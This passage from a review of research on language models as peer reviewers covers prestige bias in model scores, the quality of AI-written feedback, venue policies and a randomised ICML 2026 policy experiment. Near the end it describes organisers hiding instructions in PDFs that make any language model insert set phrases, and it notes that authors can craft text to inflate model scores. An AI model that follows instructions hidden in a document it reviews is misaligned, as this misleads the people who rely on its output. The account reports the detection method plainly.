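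Huang and Zhou's results fit this pattern. Averaging five runs raised GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation with human scores to 0.482, and a similar calculation suggests that averaging unlimited runs would raise it to only about 0.51.

After the first few runs, adding a different model probably helps more than running the same one again. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Dividing 1 by each correlation gives the limit on what adding judges can achieve. An unlimited number of judges from one family would be equal to 1.9 independent votes, and an unlimited number from different families would be equal to 2.9.

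Adding a human reviewer may help far more than adding another run or another model. If eight models have errors that correlate at 0.3, their average is equivalent to that of 2.58 independent reviewers, and a ninth model raises this to only 2.65. A human reviewer who is as accurate as one model, but whose errors are unrelated to the models', would raise it to 3.58, provided the editor gives the panel's average about two and a half times the weight of the person's score. The gain would be smaller if the same features of a preprint sway both the person's score and the models' scores.

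## The effect of author names, institutions and prestige on the scores

A famous name on a manuscript could sway a model, just as it could sway a person. To measure the effect, researchers give a model the same manuscript several times, changing only the author's name or institution, and compare the scores. Economists use a similar method to study hiring, sending employers matching CVs under different names. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, point out that the method works even better on a model because it keeps no record of earlier requests, whereas an employer would notice the same CV arriving twice.

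Researchers can isolate the effect of a name by scoring the same paper under different names. Because the text is identical, a consistent difference in scores must come from the name. One run under each name isn't enough, because scores also vary at random. Comparing different papers is less reliable. If papers from Harvard average 8 and papers from a small college average 6, the model may favour Harvard or the Harvard papers may be better. Researchers can control for author reputation, as the finance study did, but only as far as they can measure it.

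### Famous economists and famous universities

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues used this method on economics papers. Their abstract names GPT-4o, but according to their methods section they used the smaller GPT-4o mini. They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first tested whether the ratings were meaningful by using anonymous papers. They used 1,000 papers from 100 ranked economics journals, 100 papers from unranked open-access journals, and 120 fake papers written by language models. Each model rated every paper as a submission to a top-five journal, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). The models also rated qualities such as originality and rigour separately, bringing the total to 29,280 evaluations.

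All four models gave lower average ratings to papers from lower-ranked journals. They were also very lenient, recommending rejection for fewer than a tenth of the papers from ranked journals. Llama's average rating for the whole set was 5.72 out of 6. After an adjustment for length, GPT-4o mini's ratings were about half a point higher for the fake papers than for papers from the 25 leading journals. The adjustment was large because the fake papers averaged 1,427 words and the real ones about 13,500.

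The bias test used three papers from each of the 110 journals, with 27 versions of each paper. One version was anonymous, 20 carried an author's name and six carried an institution. Ten of the names belonged to leading economists, five men and five women, and the other ten were invented. Each model rated each of the 8,910 versions once. The table shows the change in rating compared with the anonymous version.

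| Attribution | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous men | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Famous women | +0.29 | -0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented men | +0.09 | -0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented women | +0.10 | -0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| London School of Economics | +0.15 | -0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
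| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | -0.06 | -0.05 | +0.03 |
| Nanyang Technological University | +0.03 | +0.03 | -0.05 | +0.07 |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | -0.15 | -0.08 | -0.02 |

A famous man's name raised GPT-4o mini's rating by 0.39 points. That is more than the 0.30 points by which papers from the top 25 journals outscored papers from journals ranked 51 to 75. Only the gap between the top 25 and the unranked journals was much larger, at 1.19 points.

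Part of the gain from a famous name came from having any name at all. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' results show a small, statistically significant gain from invented names for GPT-4o mini, although the researchers write that these names made no difference. Compared with an invented name of the same gender, a famous name raised the score by about 0.3 points for men and 0.2 for women.

The researchers interpret the gap between famous men and famous women as a penalty for women. The five women may also be less widely known than the five men, which could explain the gap. The results for invented names support this explanation, because GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama all rated the women's names at least as high as the men's.

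Claude ignored fame but favoured MIT and marked down Chulalongkorn University, in Thailand.

### Institutions, seniority and publication records

Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini, on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They attributed each paper to authors at eight highly ranked institutions and eight lower-ranked ones. GPT-4o mini gave the same whole-number score in about 78% of the comparisons. It scored the paper higher with the highly ranked institution in 15% of all comparisons, and higher with the lower-ranked one in 6–7%. All nine models tended to favor the highly ranked institutions.

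GPT-4o mini also often scored a paper higher when the author was a senior researcher instead of an undergraduate, even with the same name and institution. When the author's profile listed 100 publications at leading venues instead of none, the score rose in more than 40% of comparisons and rarely fell.

Some of the written output mentioned the institution. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". QwQ 32B treated an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon as a good sign.

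Whole-number scores can hide a preference for certain institutions. Ministral 8B, one of the smallest models, gave tied scores in about 94% of comparisons for accepted papers. Vasu and colleagues then weighted each possible score by the probability the model assigned to it, much as Thelwall and Yang did for REF articles. With the weighted scores, the highly ranked institution won 69% of the time and the lower-ranked one 27%. These differences may be tiny, because a gap of 0.01 points counts as a win. But averaging many runs, which ranks papers more finely, would also reveal a small preference of this kind.

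In their comparison of institutions, Vasu and colleagues matched names to countries, so a paper might come from Liam Smith at MIT or Tatenda Moyo at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe. This weakens the comparison because the model could be reacting to the country or the name instead of the institution's rank.

Howell and colleagues avoided this by pairing universities in the same American state: Harvard with Bridgewater State, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. They combined these with 40 names and ten recent articles from the journal *PNAS*, and collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini. When the model acted as an editor, it gave articles from the less prestigious universities quality scores about 1% lower. When it acted as a reviewer, it scored them 0.6% lower and rejected them 7.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the prestigious universities. Gender and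 race changed the quality scores by 0.3% or less on average, though women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones.

These effects are much smaller than those in economics. All ten articles had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. The results are also hard to generalise to other manuscripts because the responses, though very numerous, concern only ten articles.

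To look for a cause, Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent CVs for the same names and universities. In these CVs, people at the prestigious universities had tenure far more often, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. Tenure also went to 31% of the women and 55% of the men, compared with 41% and 54% nationally. The model had evidently learned an exaggerated link between prestige and success, and GPT-4o mini may have learned something similar.

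### Transplant papers and a null result

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, Shen, Wang and colleagues report no affiliation bias in five open models. They collected 200 transplant papers from 2024 and 2025, 50 from each quarter of the journal rankings, and asked the models to predict each paper's quarter. Each model judged every paper once with no affiliation, once with the prestigious US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the affiliation, and once with the Walter Reed Army Institute, which came last in the ranking they used.

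For each model, an overall test found no statistically significant link between the affiliation and the predicted quarter. A few shifts in single quarters were significant, but they didn't consistently favour prestigious affiliations. Qwen 2.5, for example, placed two papers in the bottom quarter with the NIH affiliation and none otherwise. The table shows how many of the 200 papers each model placed in the top half of journals.

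| Model | No affiliation | NIH | Walter Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 185 | 187 | 185 |
| Mistral 7B | 155 | 167 | 163 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 27 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 14B | 76 | 84 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57 | 71 | 61 |

All five models placed slightly more papers in the top half with the NIH affiliation than with Walter Reed (53.6% against 51.5% overall). This difference could easily be chance, but the study can't rule out a small bias. Shen and colleagues used a test that treats the three sets of judgements as if they concerned different papers. Comparing the judgements paper by paper would have been more sensitive.

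The models were also poor at the task itself, choosing the right quarter for 25% to 35% of papers when guessing would give 25%. If a model puts nearly every paper in the same one or two quarters, an affiliation is unlikely to change its answer.

Before the main test, Shen and colleagues compared four prompting strategies, using Llama 3.3 on 80 of the papers at four temperatures.

| Strategy | Papers in the right quarter |
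|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 27.5–32.5% |
| Few-shot | 20–32.5% |
| Tree of thoughts (the model works through intermediate steps) | 25–30% |
| Retrieval (the prompt includes relevant passages) | 30–35% |

Few-shot prompting did no better than zero-shot at any temperature, which fits the weak results for reference examples elsewhere. Retrieval did best, but it was the only strategy that used full papers instead of abstracts. With 80 papers, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so none of these differences is reliable.

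Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, also found no effect of affiliation, in two open models and 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Qwen2.5-VL's average scores were 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with unprestigious ones. But when the papers had no names or figures, the models gave every group an average of 7.0 to 7.2, including groups that human reviewers scored from 3.4 to 6.8. If a model barely reacts to a paper's quality, its failure to react to the affiliation is weak evidence that it is unbiased. The unprestigious institutions were also fictitious, and a model may treat an unknown name differently from one it associates with weak research.

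### Age, country, length and field

Scores can also differ between groups of papers even when the prompt contains no names. In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt had GPT-4o mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields, published between 2003 and 2023, using the REF guidelines and only the articles' titles and abstracts.

Articles from 2023 scored higher on average than articles from 2003 in all 26 fields, although the year of publication explained only 3.6% of the variation in scores within a typical field. The prompt didn't include the date, so GPT-4o may have rated an article that opened up a subject in 2003 as unoriginal because the model was trained on later work. Thelwall and Kurt took equal numbers of articles from the same journals each year to keep quality roughly constant, but they can't rule out a real improvement in quality.

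Articles with longer abstracts also scored higher, and length explained 3.3% of the variation on average. This may not be bias, because in several fields the better journals allow longer abstracts, and brief case reports have short ones.

The differences between fields were larger. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had the highest averages and veterinary science the lowest. Thelwall and Kurt recommend dividing each score by the average for the same field and year. That makes comparisons fairer if the groups are equally good, but if they aren't, it hides the real difference in their average quality.

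The country differences are the hardest to interpret. Articles with Canadian first authors scored higher in every field, while those from India scored lower than those from most other large research nations. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage. The differences could come from the choice of topic or the style of the abstract, but better-funded researchers may also produce better work. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare articles from different countries that experts had given the same grade. If the model still scored one country's articles lower, that would suggest bias, provided the experts weren't biased.

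The rubric also affects which countries' research scores well. Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025), in *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o mini score 1,566 articles by researchers in Mauritius for their value to that country. These scores barely correlated with the standard quality scores. Research that serves a small country well can therefore score poorly under criteria written for British universities.

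### Human reviewers favour known authors too

Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, who sent 3,300 potential reviewers the same finance manuscript, co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw only the junior researcher's name.

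That is a far bigger change than any in the tests of models, but the two can't be compared directly. Huber and colleagues used a single unpublished manuscript, while Pataranutaporn and colleagues used hundreds of published papers and a different scale. Shen and colleagues cite a closer comparison, in which prestigious affiliations raised acceptance by 1.7 percentage points in a test of GPT-3.5 on 30 abstracts and by 12.5 points in an earlier study of human reviewers. These figures also come from different abstracts and circumstances. None of these studies had people and models judge the same manuscripts with the same changes of name, so whether models are less biased than people remains uncertain.

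Even if affiliation is useful evidence, a score that includes reputation penalises every sound study from a lesser-known place, and a systematic reviewer appraising a study needs a judgement of the study itself. One could defend using affiliation because a strong laboratory may be more likely to have done the work carefully, and a reader can't check everything from the text. Howell and colleagues reply that the manuscripts in their experiment were identical, so the affiliation added no information about the work. That is true of the text, but it doesn't fully address what the text leaves out, such as how carefully the team collected its data.

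Human bias also affects how we test models. In the heart-disease study, the yes-or-no prompt gave GPT-4o the authors' institution, and the model had to predict whether each paper would be published in a leading journal. If journals favour prestigious institutions, removing the institution from the prompt could make the model's verdicts fairer but its predictions of publication less accurate.

### What removing names can and cannot fix

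Deleting names and affiliations before scoring is easy and stops the model from reacting to a name in the text. Howell and colleagues consider this more reliable than instructing the model to be fair, because such instructions have had weak or unstable effects in other studies.

Hiding who wrote a paper takes more than deleting the names under the title. Alharbi also removed the acknowledgements and reference lists, because thanks to colleagues and citations of one's own work can reveal the authors. Medical papers often name the hospital where the study took place and the ethics committee that approved it. Removing all of this can take away information that a reviewer may need. Without the references, for example, it is harder to judge whether a result is new.

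A model may recognise a preprint that is already public even when the authors' names are removed. GPT-4o mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* articles, although they appeared in the journal after the model's training data ended. The titles and names were apparently already in that data, from earlier preprints and news coverage. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone. That works in an experiment, but someone who did the same with a real preprint would be scoring a slightly different text.

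A paper's subject alone can give a model clues about who wrote it, even if the model has never seen the paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models were trained, along with five experts in the field as possible authors. The models narrowed the choice to a few likely authors more efficiently than people did, even without cues from style or references. However, picking from five candidates is much easier than naming an author unprompted, and a correct guess doesn't prove that the score would change.

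Removing names does not change score differences by field, age or abstract length. It also does not protect against manipulation, since authors can write text designed to raise a model's scores.

Anyone scoring preprints can test whether names influence the scores by running the same sample with real names, invented names and no names. If the scores barely change between real and invented names, the visible names probably matter little. The test can't detect bias that arises when the model recognises a paper from its title or text, because those are the same in every version.

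## What authors and editors make of the written feedback

Scores can help an editor sort manuscripts, but they don't tell an author what to fix. How well a model ranks papers might not indicate how useful its comments are. The heart-disease study can't show whether GPT-4o writes useful comments, because Yang and colleagues told it to return only five scores.

Most of the evidence on written feedback is about models other than GPT-4o, mainly GPT-4, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude. Some researchers have counted how many of a model's points human reviewers also made. Others have asked authors, editors or another model which review is better.

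### Counting the comments GPT-4 shared with human reviewers

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test, which used GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o. A program extracted each paper's text and gave GPT-4 the first 6,500 tokens, about half of a typical *Nature*-family article. GPT-4 then outlined the paper's significance, reasons to accept and to reject it, and suggestions for improvement.

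Liang and colleagues did this for 3,096 papers accepted by 15 *Nature*-family journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, all with public human reviews. GPT-4 also did the matching. It reduced each review to a list of criticisms, paired those that made the same point, and rated each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. The researchers kept only the pairs rated 7 or higher. They also checked 12,035 possible pairs by hand and found that the automated matching had caught 88% of the true matches, and that 78% of the matches it reported were right.

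The study's main measure is the hit rate, the share of one review's comments that another review also makes. If GPT-4 makes eight comments and a human reviewer makes three of the same points, the hit rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

| Comparison | *Nature* family | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's comments, against one human reviewer | 30.9% | 39.2% |
| One human reviewer's comments, against another | 28.6% | 35.3% |
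| GPT-4's comments on a different paper, against one human reviewer | 0.4% | 3.9% |

GPT-4's comments therefore overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments did with each other. The last row reports a test of whether GPT-4's comments were so general that they would fit any paper. Liang and colleagues swapped its reviews between papers (within the same journal and subject area for the *Nature* family), and the overlap almost vanished.

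Hit rates reward obvious comments, though, since a reviewer who makes only the most common complaints will often match someone. In the *Nature*-family reviews, GPT-4 made 32% of the points that three or more people had raised, but only 11% of those that one person had raised. Liang and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4 finds the major problems. Some of the points it missed may matter just as much, since only one of three reviewers may notice a fatal flaw in a statistical method.

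The overlap was higher for rejected ICLR papers, at 47.1% between GPT-4 and a human reviewer and 43.8% between two human reviewers. This is probably because weak papers have more obvious faults. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 43.8% as the GPT-4 figure, and Stanford HAI's *Researchers Use GPT-4 To Generate Feedback on Scientific Manuscripts* (2023) repeats the mistake.)

GPT-4 also stressed different things than human reviewers did. It commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often, and on novelty about one-eleventh as often. It was twice as likely to ask for tests on more datasets, but human reviewers were nearly seven times as likely to ask for ablation studies.

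### What the authors thought

Liang and colleagues then invited researchers to upload their own papers and rate the feedback. Of the 308 who took part, 57.4% found it helpful or very helpful. 82.4% found it more useful than feedback from at least some human reviewers, but about half of that group (41.9% of all participants) also found it less helpful than feedback from many human reviewers. Only 20.4% found it more helpful than human feedback generally.

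The participants were volunteers in AI and computational biology, recruited through mailing lists and emails to people who had posted preprints. People curious about language models were probably more likely to reply, so the survey may overstate how much researchers in general would like the feedback.

Participants mainly complained that the comments were generic and vague, and one found no in-depth criticism of the model's design. This doesn't contradict the swapping test. A request to try a method on more datasets can fit only one paper because it names the method and the datasets, yet a reviewer could write it without understanding the paper.

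More recent models still differ from people in what they criticise, and from each other in tone. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, reviews by models from three companies criticised missing comparisons with other methods more often than human reviews did, and computing costs less often. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counts phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. Such phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. The GPT reviews also referred to particular figures, tables and equations more often than the human reviews did, while the Llama reviews rarely did. Leniency can therefore affect the text of a review as well as its score, to a degree that depends on the model.

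### A model that comments on human reviews

At ICLR 2025, a model gave feedback to the reviewers instead of the authors. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported this randomised trial in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026. They randomly assigned the papers to three groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews were eligible for feedback.

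An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a program sent the review and the paper to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers chose this model after a blind comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two copies of the model drafted suggestions, and three further steps merged, pruned and formatted them. The suggestions dealt with vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. The feedback cited the paper's table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

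Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The 26.6% figure excludes 3,521 eligible reviews that received no feedback, mostly because the model found nothing to improve. Counting all of those as unrevised lowers the share to 22.4%, which is still more than twice the control group's rate, so the feedback did prompt revisions.

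The later effects were small. Eligible reviews grew by an average of 14 words more than the others. Authors' replies to them were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. But Thakkar and colleagues took these examples only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Length may also have helped the revised reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding useful information.

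The program started from a person's review, so these results don't test a model that reviews papers alone. Thakkar and colleagues designed it to improve existing points rather than suggest new ones, and a model that can spot vague criticism may still be unable to write good criticism itself. The program did not recommend whether to accept the paper, and the area chairs never saw its suggestions. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the goal as better discussion between authors and reviewers.

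*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers after a live deployment and found mixed views of such tools, with both opportunities and tensions. It recommends designs that protect the reviewer's expertise and responsibility.

### One AI review for each of 22,977 papers

The AAAI conference went much further for its 2026 meeting, giving every main-track paper that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system wrote all 22,977 AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

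The system used GPT-5 to examine each paper in five stages: its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, which avoids the worst effects of leniency, a real risk with GPT-4o. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o accepted nearly all of 137 manuscripts from a computational linguistics conference.

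Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members how far they agreed with statements about individual reviews, on a scale from -2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on the other three. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Gap in average rating |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI better by 0.61 |
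| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Making technical errors | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

The advantage was larger among authors than among committee members. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

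In 320 written responses, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Respondents also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and a shallow understanding of the field. GPT-4 rarely mentioned novelty in 2023, and GPT-4o's marks for importance did not predict publication in finance. Those results come from different tasks, but all suggest that judging a paper's importance is harder for these models than finding something to criticise.

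Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found no invented references, once a well-known fault of language models. The only error was a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

The committee members saw the AI reviews as an addition to human ones. Nearly half (46.6%) agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and slightly more (49.4%) agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% reported that the AI review changed their view of the paper.

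The size of the advantage is uncertain, because few people responded and the mix of respondents differed between AI and human reviews. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. They gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors judge all reviews more harshly than committee members do, this difference alone would make the human reviews look worse. Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately, which is the fairer comparison.

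Authors may also resent the human reviewers, whose scores could get a paper rejected, more than an AI review without a score. Such resentment can't fully explain the thoroughness result, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

### AI reviews against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review researchers' drafts before they go to a journal. This is a much harder test than a comparison with conference reviewers, who are often overworked. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about the service, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

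The sample contained 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, in separate sessions. In one session it received the anonymised manuscript and the human reviewers' guidelines, and had no tools. In the other it received a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per paper.

Another company's model, GPT-5.5, was the main judge. It first identified, from the paper alone, which topics a review should cover, so that reviews of a paper without figures would not be compared on that topic. It then compared the human and AI reviews on those topics and overall. Former editors of major journals also compared a sample of the reviews without knowing which were AI-written.

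The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of that in the human reviews. Based on studies of older models, King and Worthington had expected a mixed result.

Models used as judges can favour text written by other models, so the researchers tested for this bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, because a fluent review can be wrong.

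These checks address style and accuracy, but two models may also tend to favor the same content in a review. If both favor a long list of extra analyses, GPT-5.5 will score Claude higher for suggesting them, however the human review is worded. Using a model from another company reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human reviews. They had AI agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 ICLR papers, and measured the similarity of the reviews from their embeddings. The average similarity was 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human reviews. The agents also repeated phrases across papers. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in reviews of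 fewer than 1%.

The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. A model used as a judge could therefore prefer an AI review for reasons that people don't share. Baumann and colleagues did not ask models to choose between reviews, so their results make this bias plausible but don't measure it. A bias in model judges also can't explain why the former editors preferred the AI reviews.

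### Heng Li's objections

The computational biologist Heng Li (2026) argues in *Is AI review better than human review?* that the editors were not ideal judges either. They would not have read the papers as closely as the authors or the original reviewers, so they could not fully assess the scientific depth of each review. This objection is reasonable, because a criticism can look penetrating to someone who doesn't know that the field settled the question years ago. King and Worthington's count of incorrect claims partly addresses the problem, but a correct criticism can still be unimportant.

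Li is more concerned with what happens after the review. Journals usually require authors to answer every comment, including weak ones they could ignore if they only wanted ideas. An AI review may contain dozens of comments, and Li recalls a paper for which an AI produced more than 30 bullet points. AAAI did not require point-by-point answers to its AI reviews, and Li found no study that tested AI reviews in a realistic journal process. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether the reviews led to better revisions.

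Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally consider human reviews better. That conclusion is too strong, because the AAAI authors rated AI reviews higher on most criteria. Li also concedes that authors may favour whichever review gives them less to do.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Several other comparisons from 2026 favour human reviewers, at least in part. *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026) surveyed researchers who had compared AI and human reviews. According to Li's summary, those researchers rated the human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

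Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok (2026), in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, examined 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement. According to King and Worthington's summary of the results, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

King and Worthington also cite a study by Zancanaro and colleagues that is closer in subject to the heart-disease preprints. Two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who or what had written each review. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

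| Papers | Basis of the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 submissions | Ratings by authors and committee members | AI better on six of nine criteria |
| 124 rapidPeer drafts | Judgements by GPT-5.5 and former editors | AI better on every criterion |
| 40 cardiology manuscripts | Blind ratings by two editors | AI better on five of seven criteria |
| 119 *BMJ Open* articles | Substantive points in the reviews | Human reviews more detailed and varied |
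| Papers in the *EMBO reports* survey | Ratings by authors | Human reviews better except on clarity and politeness |

The studies tested different models. A 2023 result for GPT-4 is weak evidence about Claude Opus 4.8, and "ChatGPT" covers models of very different ability. The prompts also range from a single request to the five-stage system at AAAI. Biswas and colleagues found that their full system caught more planted errors than a single prompt did, so a weak result with a basic prompt may be partly due to the prompt.

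The judges also differ in their knowledge and possible biases. An author knows which criticism would change the paper, but may dislike a reviewer who recommended rejection. An editor has less at stake but knows less about the study. A model can compare hundreds of reviews on the same criteria, but may have the same biases as the model that wrote them. Authors preferred AI reviews at AAAI and human ones in the *EMBO reports* survey, so the type of judge can't explain all the disagreement.

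The criteria probably matter as much. Thoroughness, clarity and the number of useful suggestions favour a model, since fatigue doesn't limit its output. A human specialist has a better chance on originality of insight or knowing which problem matters most. Averaging many criteria can hide the specialist's advantage. A review that scores well on eight items but fails to mention that the control group is wrong would win most such comparisons and still be the worse review for an editor.

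Researchers could separate these explanations by having authors, editors and models judge the same set of human and AI reviews on the same criteria. They could also follow the papers afterwards to see which comments led to changes that independent experts considered improvements.

### What journals and conferences allow

Most venues that let reviewers use language models restrict how they use them. Kim and colleagues surveyed the 2025 and 2026 rules, mainly at computer science conferences, and found four broad approaches.

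| What reviewers may use a model for | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026 |
| Improving the language of their reviews | CHI, *Nature*, *PNAS* |
| Language and help with background or concepts | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review |
| No particular use forbidden, but reviewers must disclose it and take responsibility | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 |

*How is AI used in peer review?* (Feetham-Walker, 2025) reports that IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, does not permit reviewers to write reports with generative AI. About a third of the 348 researchers in its survey nevertheless used AI tools to support their reviewing. In IOP Publishing's *ai and peer review 2025 results*, 57% of respondents said they would be unhappy if reviewers of their own papers used AI to write the reports.

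These rules apply to individual reviewers, so a venue can ban them from using a model and still commission official AI reviews itself. The journal TMLR, for example, is deploying an AI reviewer to assess whether papers are sound.

### The experiment at ICML 2026

In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models, which allowed Kim and colleagues to test whether a ban changes the outcome of peer review. One policy banned the models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29.4% of papers.

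The conference randomly moved 1,686 of the remaining papers to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. It accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher.

Kim and colleagues also compared the two policies among reviewers who were willing to follow either and had been assigned one at random. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the average difference in score was 0.002 points, with a margin of error of 0.07. The quality ratings did not differ.

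This is strong evidence that the choice between these two policies hardly affected scores, but much weaker evidence about the effect of using a model, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. An AI-text detector classified 48% of the reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% for the permissive group.

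If the policy changed the share of reviewers using models by only the 13 percentage points that the detector found, an average effect of half a point per user would shift the group average by 0.065 points, which is within the margin of error. In the survey, reported use differed by 69 percentage points between the policies (22.5% and 91.5%). If that figure is closer to the truth, the same rough calculation suggests that the average effect could be at most about 0.1 points per user. Neither measure of use is reliable enough to show which estimate is right.

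The permissive policy also banned having a model judge the paper, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a model wrote the reviews.

To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs for any language model to include two particular phrases in its output. They caught 398 reviewers this way and rejected 497 of those reviewers' submissions. A reviewer who never uploaded the PDF, or who removed the phrases, would have avoided detection.

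### Confidentiality and public preprints

One reason for these rules is that a submitted manuscript is usually confidential, and a reviewer who pastes it into a chatbot gives it to an outside company. Conferences run by the ACM, a computing society, forbid reviewers to share a paper's content with language models. *Nature* permits it if the tool is not "unsecured or public". ICML's permissive policy required tools that don't train on users' data and limit how long they keep it. For its own AI reviews, AAAI had an agreement with OpenAI that the company would keep no inputs or outputs.

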